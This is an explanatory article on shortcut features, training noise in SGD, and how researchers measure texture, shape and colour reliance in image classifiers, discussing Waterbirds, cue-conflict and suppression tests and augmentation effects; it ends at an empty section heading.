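# Training noise, shortcut features and texture reliance in image classifiers

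## Shortcut features and the noise in training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using pictures whose labels are already known, and it checks only whether the network's labels are correct. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can label them correctly by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Grass here is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. The cues a network uses depend on its data and its training procedure, including the randomness in the usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

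### Scores, confidence and loss

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so 30,000 in all, as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, counts them. The network turns this list into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the scores a₁, …, a_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

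pⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with pⱼ = 0.9 are right nine times in ten, although pⱼ is commonly read as the network's confidence in class j. Scores of 2 and 0 give confidences of 0.88 and 0.12. Tripling both scores raises the higher confidence to 0.998 without changing the prediction.

Training also needs a measure of error, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes it equals log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 2.13 for a margin of −2 and 6.00 for a margin of −6, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a less confident one. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing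 the margins even after the network classifies every picture correctly.

### The SGD update and its noise

The gradient of the loss records how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. In full-batch gradient descent every step uses the average gradient over all n training images. SGD uses a small random sample B of b images, a minibatch:

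w_new = w − η · (1/b) · Σ_{i in B} ∇ℓᵢ(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, b is the batch size and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

SGD noise is the random difference between the gradient on the minibatch and the gradient on the whole training set. It averages out to zero because every image has the same chance of being in the batch. If the gradient for a single weight has variance σ² across images, the sum of b independent draws has variance bσ². Dividing the sum by b gives the minibatch average and divides the variance by b², which leaves σ²/b. The typical error is the square root of this variance, σ/√b, so a batch four times as large halves it.

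Real training does not draw images independently, since no image appears twice in the same batch. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give a short proof that, for a batch of b images out of n, the covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient is exactly (1/b)(1 − b/n) times the covariance matrix of the single-image gradients. The second factor is zero when b = n, because full-batch gradient descent has no SGD noise. For a batch of 100 out of 50,000 images it is 0.998, so the simple 1/b rule is good enough. Batch size scales the noise equally in every direction, so at any batch size the noise is strongest in the directions where the single-image gradients vary most.

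The learning rate η multiplies the gradient noise, so each step adds a random displacement with variance η²σ²/b, where b is the batch size and σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. Covering the same stretch of training takes about 1/η steps, so the total variance is about ησ²/b. Researchers therefore use the ratio of learning rate to batch size to gauge the SGD noise in a training run. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) tested this ratio on a convolutional network in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They found that different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy as long as the ratio stayed the same and the batch was not too large.

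This is only a rough gauge, because the sum above assumes that the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next. Practitioners usually shuffle the training set and use each image exactly once per epoch, so if the early batches pull the weights too far one way, the remaining ones must pull them back. Smith and colleagues prove that, to first order in the learning rate, the noise cancels completely by the end of the epoch. The second-order effects that remain are some random scatter between runs and a systematic shift of the average path towards weights where the minibatch gradients are small.

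They also tested whether the random scatter or the systematic shift helps accuracy. Their modified SGD takes several small steps on the same minibatch before moving to the next, which keeps the first-order noise for a given total step but weakens the systematic shift. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with sixteen. This is mainly evidence about one family of networks on one dataset, but it means that a benefit from a higher learning rate or a smaller batch need not come from random scatter.

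### Noise within a run and differences between runs

Two runs of the same training program can also produce different networks, and SGD noise is only one of the reasons. A random seed typically fixes the starting weights, the order of the images and any random cropping or flipping. In a small example from Hanada, only the starting weights vary. The network is trained on XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Every step uses all four training examples, so there is no SGD noise, but after 100,000 steps the network gives a good result only once in three or four attempts.

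Repeating an SGD run with the same seed, on hardware that does its arithmetic in a fixed order, gives identical weights, even though every step is noisy. So the spread between seeds does not measure SGD noise, and averaging over seeds does not remove a systematic shift caused by that noise, because the shift is present in every run. To study SGD noise, an experimenter has to change the learning rate or the batch size and repeat each setting with several seeds.

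### Shortcut and core features

Hanada suggests one intuition for why training noise might affect shortcuts. Suppose that a few training pictures show huskies in snow. The loss on the full training set may then have a dip at weights that implement the rule "snow means dog". The loss on minibatches without those pictures lacks this dip, so the weights can move out of it. This is an illustration, not a result, and it suits rare coincidences best, because a shortcut that holds for 95% of the images is present in practically every minibatch.

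*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcut learning. It sorts the rules a classifier could follow by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both of these tests but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended rule passes all three tests.

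"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes also appear in the other corners, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned location instead of shape. The paper also cites a more serious case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

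Researchers do not agree on a formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use:

- a cue that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails under distribution shift, meaning a change in the kind of data;
- a cue whose association with the label is not causal;
- a brittle cue, which small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can overturn.

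The three definitions do not pick out the same cues. In a photograph of a duck on a lake, the causal definition counts the lake as a shortcut because the lake does not make the bird a duck, and this holds even if every duck in every test is on water. Applying that definition requires a causal account of how the pictures came about, which nobody has for millions of photographs from the web. The brittleness definition covers faint patterns that people cannot see, but it would usually not count the lake as a shortcut, since turning a lake into a forest takes large changes to the picture.

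Distribution shift is the easiest of the three to test. The test needs only a set of images in which the cue no longer matches the label, and nearly all experiments on the subject work this way, so this is the working definition from here on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formalize it in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* by splitting an image into two parts. For a given label, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, while the distribution of the other part changes. A core feature is thus a cue that keeps its relationship to the label when conditions change. Many papers say "spurious feature" for "shortcut feature". The drawback of the definition is that it depends on the test, because a cue can be a shortcut under one change of conditions and reliable under another.

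Li and colleagues propose a definition that also takes the trained classifier into account. They compare pairs of images that agree on one cue and differ on the other, and count how often the classifier wrongly gives the two images different labels or the same label. The resulting shortcut bias lies between 0 and 1. A classifier that sorts coloured digits by colour alone has a bias of 1, because it gives different labels to every pair with the same digit class and different colours, and the same label to every pair with the same colour and different digit classes. The measure is useful, but it seems too broad as a definition, because they also prove that any classifier with accuracy above zero but below 100% has some shortcut relative to the core feature. Ordinary errors would therefore count as shortcut learning.

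### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. They built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. These images, in which the shortcut agrees with the label, make up the majority group, and the remaining 5% make up the minority group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

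Now suppose a classifier uses only the background. It labels every majority image correctly and every minority image wrongly, so its average accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. A classifier that ignores the background and recognises 95% of the birds in every group has the same average accuracy, so only the accuracy by group distinguishes the two.

The 95% also depends on how the groups are weighted. The background classifier would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of majority and minority images. The Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

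Real networks can come close to the extreme case. After one epoch of ordinary training on Waterbirds, a ResNet50 (a widely used 50-layer network, here pretrained on other images) had an average test accuracy of 93.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 epochs, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network labelled every training image correctly, including the minority images, so its weakness on the worst group could not be seen in the training accuracy.

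However, a network might do badly on a group simply because it has seen few examples of it, so low worst-group accuracy isn't conclusive evidence of a shortcut. The smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

### The datasets

A handful of datasets come up again and again in this research. Some have a known shortcut:

- Waterbirds has the bird as its core cue and the background as its shortcut. Some of its original labels were wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.
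- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, 162,770 of them for training; the label is hair colour (blond or dark), the core cue is the hair and the shortcut is gender.
- Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in colours that usually go with the label, so that the shape of the digit is the core cue and its colour is the shortcut.
- The MNIST-CIFAR "domino" images each join a handwritten digit to a small photograph; the object in the photograph is the core cue and the digit is the shortcut.

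The others are ordinary collections of photographs in which nobody planted a shortcut:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of objects and animals in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels.
- ImageNet, in its standard version, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes; backgrounds are one suspected shortcut, and how far networks rely on texture is a debate of its own.
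- Living17 regroups animal images from ImageNet into 17 broader classes, such as bears and spiders.

Different papers use different versions of Coloured MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues use all ten digits as classes, and the colour disagrees with the label in 2.5% of the training images. Li and colleagues use two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, coloured red and green. Accuracies on the two versions are not comparable, since guessing gives 10% with ten classes and 50% with two.

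Papers also disagree about which CelebA label is the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues predict hair colour and treat gender as the shortcut, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) does the same. In this standard setup, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 training images. Barsbey and colleagues instead describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one. This is probably a wording error, since they cite Sagawa and colleagues for their use of the dataset, but it leaves some doubt about which label their CelebA networks predicted.

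## Measuring reliance on texture, shape and colour

ImageNet has no majority and minority groups to compare, so researchers have to alter its images to find out whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or by its fur. A cue-conflict test combines the shape of one class with the texture of another and records which of the two classes the network predicts. A suppression test weakens one kind of cue and measures how far accuracy falls. The two tests have produced apparently opposite results for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

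### The cue-conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether texture matters more to CNNs than the usual account at the time implied. In that account, early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into parts and then whole objects. The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was typically a patch of its skin or fur. Manufactured objects often have no obvious texture of their own, so the bottle texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The study included only pictures that all four of its networks classified correctly.

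The researchers then merged the pictures by style transfer. This technique adjusts an image step by step, using a trained network to compare its features with those of the two pictures. The image has to match the object photograph in where features appear, and the texture picture in which features tend to occur together, regardless of location. The result might be a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in total. The analysis leaves out the 80 images in which both cues come from the same category.

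The study also used silhouettes and line drawings, which are simpler tests, and CNNs did much worse on them than people did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing just because the drawing looks unlike anything in its training set. Style transfer keeps the images closer to photographs.

Ten people saw each cue-conflict image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The networks chose among their usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the researchers mapped onto the 16 categories. The score is the shape bias:

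shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of images classified by their shape, and N_texture is the number classified by their texture. Answers that match neither cue are not counted.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs, all designs from 2012 to 2015, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Most of these networks usually classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

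### Recognition from small patches

A network can do without outlines only if small details carry enough information for the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how much information such details carry. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that scores each small square window of the image separately for every class, then averages the scores. The arrangement of the windows therefore cannot affect the result.

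On images 224 pixels wide, windows of 33 by 33 pixels gave a top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) of 87.6%. Windows of 17 by 17 pixels gave 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. An unmodified ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

BagNets also make it easy to see which parts of an image the model uses as evidence for a class. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the ImageNet photographs hold the fish up. In this ordinary dataset, the fingers are a shortcut feature that is neither the texture nor the shape of the fish.

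The success of BagNets does not show that ordinary CNNs work the same way, although VGG-16 comes close. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with an algorithm that preserves the statistics of small features, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. They also masked several parts of an image, separately and together. In VGG-16, when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect of masking them together was close to the sum of their separate effects, as it would be in a BagNet. In deeper networks the parts interacted more. A 33-pixel window is large enough to hold a beak or an eye, so success with small windows is evidence for local cues in general, not specifically for texture.

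### Shape bias in newer networks

Later CNNs still favour texture on the cue-conflict images, though less strongly. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) reports a shape bias of 18% for a ResNet-101, and of 35% and 46% for the more recent ConvNeXt-L and RegNetY.

Networks that learn from images and text together have a higher shape bias. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and its ViT-L/14 version has a shape bias of about 60%. This version is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which connect an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model. When asked to pick the best of the 16 labels, these models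 had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. Rewording the question could lower the figure to 49% or raise it to 72%.

The evidence that the language model causes the higher figures is weak. The models ranged from 9.5 points less shape-biased than their own image encoders to 7.4 points more.

These figures come from the generation of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which is now old. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer open models on seven other cue conflicts, but not on shape against texture. The closest of the seven combines the coarse light and dark areas of one object with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, compared with 42% and 44% for two Gemma-4 models, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60% for InternVL3.5-8B. Fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture,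 so these percentages do not measure shape bias. However, these recent models still weigh visual cues differently from people and from one another.

A single percentage also hides differences between objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce images, sometimes as well as labelling them, rely more on shape than traditional CNNs do, but that the balance varies strongly with the object. The method of averaging therefore matters. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) normally reports the median of the categories' shape biases, which can differ from the shape bias calculated over all images together.

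### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) chose a title that contradicts the original, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They make three criticisms of the method:

- The texture cue contains more than texture. It brings along colours and pieces of contour, so that a "chair texture" can include recognisable parts of chairs.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from the whole image, so the texture class gets more of it.
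- People answered by clicking on icons that show silhouettes. This may have nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure.

The first criticism is well founded. Geirhos and colleagues openly define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which allows small shapes inside it. Their bottle texture, for example, is made of bottles. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the shape cue is also hard to separate from texture. They tested networks on pure shape pictures and found that accuracy by class on the merged images' shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and much less with accuracy on silhouettes. The test may therefore be a poor measure of how much networks rely on the outline of the whole object.

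In a control experiment in the original study, the researchers filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the surroundings white. CNNs still had a texture bias, but a weaker one, so texture in the background probably explains part of the original result. However, filling a silhouette also removes all the contours inside the object, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background.

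The icons could only have influenced the human participants, so they cannot explain the networks' low shape bias. In another control, people who were told to ignore shape and click on the texture category still showed a substantial shape bias. But they used the same icons, which may still have influenced them.

Kim and colleagues add that many of the images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to identify the cues and computed Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose among all 1,000 classes, they named the shape class for 4% of the images and the texture class for 21%, so their shape bias is calculated from a quarter of their answers.

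The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20%. This problem arose when Kim and colleagues reduced the number of bits used to store each ResNet weight from 32 to as few as 2, which reduces the computing resources a network needs but makes it less accurate. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose, but sensitivity to both shape and texture fell on the researchers' own test images.

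### The suppression test

Burgert and colleagues replace the conflict with a measurement of loss. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and changed them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide, so parts of the object survive but its outline does not.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide. This also breaks up the contours of the parts.
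- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. Surfaces become smoother while strong edges stay fairly sharp.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They could then choose from an alphabetical list of category names, instead of icons, or answer "not clear".

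Relative accuracy is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. The table gives it as a percentage.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
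| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50, whose training images were altered only by random cropping and flipping, loses far more from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from anything else. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture keeps 62% rather than 28%, so the weakness is not built into the architecture. However, the EfficientNet row shows that a modern recipe does not guarantee this improvement. CLIP comes closest to the human figures.

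They also applied the test to medical and remote-sensing images, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five datasets per domain with the same basic augmentation. The medical classifiers depended more on colour, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, except on the one dataset of greyscale chest X-rays. Smoothing hurt the classifiers of aerial and satellite images much more than the others, since fields and residential areas differ largely in their surface patterns. If these results are right, the question of whether CNNs rely on texture has no general answer, even for a fixed architecture.

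### How far the new result holds

The choice of photographs may have made texture look less important than it is. The researchers mostly used the images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. These images are easy, with cues that suit a ResNet-50. With texture suppressed, relative accuracy was 80% on the selected images but averaged only 62% across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The same ranking still held across those classes, where relative accuracy averaged 24% with local shape suppressed. Of the 1,000 classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture, with exceptions including corn, zebra and stone wall.

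The scoring rule matters less. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above 0.5, which penalises networks that spread probability across categories. Under the usual rule, which takes the highest-scoring category as the answer, the basic ResNet-50's accuracy was 36% instead of 28% with local shape suppressed, and 84% instead of 80% with texture suppressed.

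Shuffling also creates straight edges where tiles meet, which could confuse a network on their own. To check this, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders of the shuffled tiles onto the unshuffled image. With a 4 by 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 81% on these images and 55% on the shuffled ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, the scores were 54% and 7%. As they say, shuffling clearly does additional damage, but the grid lines alone account for between a third and a half of the loss. Some of that may be a real effect of shape rather than an artefact, because the lines also interrupt the object's contours.

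The artificial edges also complicate the comparison between recipes. The modern recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so the network was trained on images with similar edges. This could make it look less reliant on local shape than it is. The control gives this idea only limited support, because the modern ResNet-50 scored 55% with the 8 by 8 grid lines, hardly better than the basic one.

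A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the two kinds of suppression are equally strong. By the paper's own measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would be expected to perform worse on the shuffled images than on the filtered ones. The shape measure probably exaggerates the loss of shape, since it compares edges position by position. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers such measures, although the object is as recognisable as before.

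Jiang and colleagues try to put both kinds of suppression on one scale. They describe every image by a fixed set of handcrafted features, which record the strength of patterns of different sizes in different regions. From the unaltered images they work out the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories. In that space they compute J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. Their index of damage is

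SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

An index of 0 means the alteration has left the categories as separable as before. They then compare blurring, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which suppresses shape, at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues and supports the older view that CNNs rely more on texture.

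The calibration is a good idea, but it cannot account for all of the reversal, because the alterations also changed, from a bilateral filter to Gaussian blur and from shuffling to warping. At one fixed setting of each, without any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping; the ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Gaussian blur also softens contours, whereas warping bends them without cutting them. The index also depends on the handcrafted features. Jiang and colleagues derive up to 512 components from the same 800 images that serve as the clean baseline, which may overstate how separable the categories were before the images were altered. They limit their result to the alterations, models, images and features they used.

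### Where local shape ends and texture begins

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues limit the term to repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of parts as local shape. A network that detects small parts regardless of their arrangement would therefore be texture-biased in the first study and reliant on local shape in the second. Both sets of results are compatible with such a network. The basic ResNet-50 seems to rely little on the outline of the whole object, since it keeps 83% of its accuracy when the 3 by 3 shuffle destroys that outline.

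Shuffling an image in a 6 by 6 grid disrupts local patterns as well as the arrangement of parts, so a loss of accuracy does not show that a classifier used the arrangement. A BagNet with 33-pixel windows is designed to ignore the arrangement, yet it could lose much of its accuracy under this shuffle. In a 224-pixel image, only about 3% of its possible windows fit entirely inside one tile, and the rest contain a seam. With a 3 by 3 grid, about 44% fit inside one tile. With 9-pixel windows, about two thirds fit even on the 6 by 6 grid. The large loss in the basic ResNet-50 is therefore reasonable evidence against reliance on very fine texture alone, but it does not show whether the network relied on part contours or on other patterns 20 or 30 pixels across.

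### Other measures

Heinert and colleagues ran a test similar to the suppression test and got nearly the opposite result. They removed texture with a process that lets colours spread along edges but hardly across them, which leaves surfaces almost flat. They removed shape by dividing the image into 32 irregular cells and filling each with a random piece of the same image. A ResNet-101 classified 33% of the flattened images correctly and 85% of the shuffled ones. In the suppression test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape. The two studies used different networks and images, but they also differed in how strongly they removed texture. Heinert and colleagues ran their process for 16,384 steps. A researcher can seemingly get either ranking of texture and shape by choosing how strongly to suppress each cue.

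Comparisons between networks are safer, because every network gets the same images. Heinert and colleagues divide each of the two accuracies by its average over the 43 classifiers in the study, then combine the results into a shape score. This score correlates strongly with the original shape bias, so the cue-conflict test may rank networks sensibly even if its absolute values are in doubt. Their score also lacks an absolute reference point, because dividing by the averages makes 0.5 the score of a network typical of the 43, not of one that uses both cues equally.

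Kim and colleagues built new test images that show each cue in a purer form. They chose ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberry. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Their measure of sensitivity is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking, so second place scores 1/2. Texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of both sensitivities. For a ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A value of 0.49 means the two sensitivities were almost equal, but it depends on how recognisable the selected shapes and textures are, and other classes could have moved it in either direction.

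Global shape needs a separate test, since a network can use texture and still be good at recognising outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests it with generated pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so local details cannot distinguish the two. A network scores only if it recognises both pictures, and guessing among nine categories would achieve this for one pair in 81 on average.

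Scores for the 86 networks ranged from almost zero to nearly human. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 24% of the pairs, while a transformer of the same size trained on images with text (SigLIP) solved 78%, although their ImageNet accuracies were within two points. Scores correlated moderately with shape bias (0.64). Methods that raise shape bias, such as training on stylised images, hardly improved scores on this test. They apparently make networks use texture less without making them much better at recognising whole shapes. However, the pictures are generated paintings on grey backgrounds, so a low score could also come from unfamiliarity with that kind of image.

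### Preference and dependence

The cue-conflict and suppression tests would disagree even if both were perfect, because they measure different things. Suppose a network separates two classes by the margin

m = 3t + 2s

where t is +1 if the texture belongs to the correct class, −1 if it belongs to the other class and 0 if there is no texture, and s does the same for shape. On an ordinary image the margin is 5. If texture and shape conflict, the texture always wins, so the shape bias is 0%. But if the texture disappears, the margin is still 2, and if the shape disappears it is 3. The network remains correct in both cases. It has a complete preference for texture and does not depend on it at all.

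A network that recognises an object only when both shape and texture cues are present would fail each suppression test. On cue-conflict images, it would tend to give answers that match neither cue, and the shape-bias formula excludes those answers.

Which test is more useful depends on how conditions might change. A cue-conflict test can predict errors when a cue becomes misleading, because it imitates that situation. In the minority groups of Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the wrong class. A suppression test suits cases in which a cue fades or disappears, as when a camera is out of focus or a scan lacks colour. It also depends less on the pair of classes, so it can be used on medical and satellite images.

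Neither test determines whether texture is a shortcut feature, because that depends on whether texture stays correlated with the label. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared an ordinary CNN with one modified to favour shape. The modified network was 3.1 points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse at telling dog breeds apart. Shape bias may not explain all of that loss, since the two networks were practically equal on a dataset made up entirely of textures. But a dog's coat is a legitimate clue to its breed, so a classifier that ignored it would lose a core feature.

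## How augmentation, pre-training and data change the cues a classifier uses

Burgert and colleagues compared a basic training recipe with a modern one and found that the same ResNet-50 architecture can depend heavily on local shape or much less so. A modern recipe changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change matters. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) changed the parts of the recipe separately and measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) had by far the largest effect.

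### Whether CNNs can learn shape

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs favour texture because shape is hard for them to learn. They used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large version of another, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and fewer epochs. Navon figures are very different from photographs, but the result makes it unlikely that the architecture alone causes texture bias.

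Networks trained on ImageNet also retain a good deal of information about shape. The researchers froze such networks and trained linear classifiers on their internal activations for the cue-conflict images. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, these classifiers identified the shape class 78% of the time and the texture class 66% of the time. Using ResNet-50, they identified shape 66% of the time and texture 81%. Guessing would be right 6% of the time in either case. Shape became harder to recover in the last layers, so the networks compute it but give it little weight in the final decision.

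### Cropping, colour and noise

Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each picture, stretched to a fixed size. A small crop of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but no outline, so Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping makes shape a less reliable cue than texture. Cropping only from the centre raised shape bias in all four networks they tested, by 5 to 9 points. For ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Raising the minimum size of the random crops also increased shape bias and reduced accuracy.

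Other alterations keep the outline but make the surface less informative. Colour distortion breaks the link between a class and its usual colours, blur removes fine detail, and added noise obscures it. Combined one at a time with random crops, they raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.8%, 25.2% and 30.7% respectively. Rotating the images by quarter turns made no difference. The effects accumulate, as the next table shows. Each row adds one change to the recipe in the row above, and all figures are percentages.

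| Recipe | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
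| + more frequent alterations | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

By the end, the network classified images correctly by shape more than three times as often, so the rise in shape bias was not just the result of fewer texture choices. But shape bias was a poor predictor of the gain in sketch accuracy. Colour distortion alone produced most of that gain, while the last three changes raised shape bias by 26 points and sketch accuracy by less than one point.

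### Training objectives and architectures

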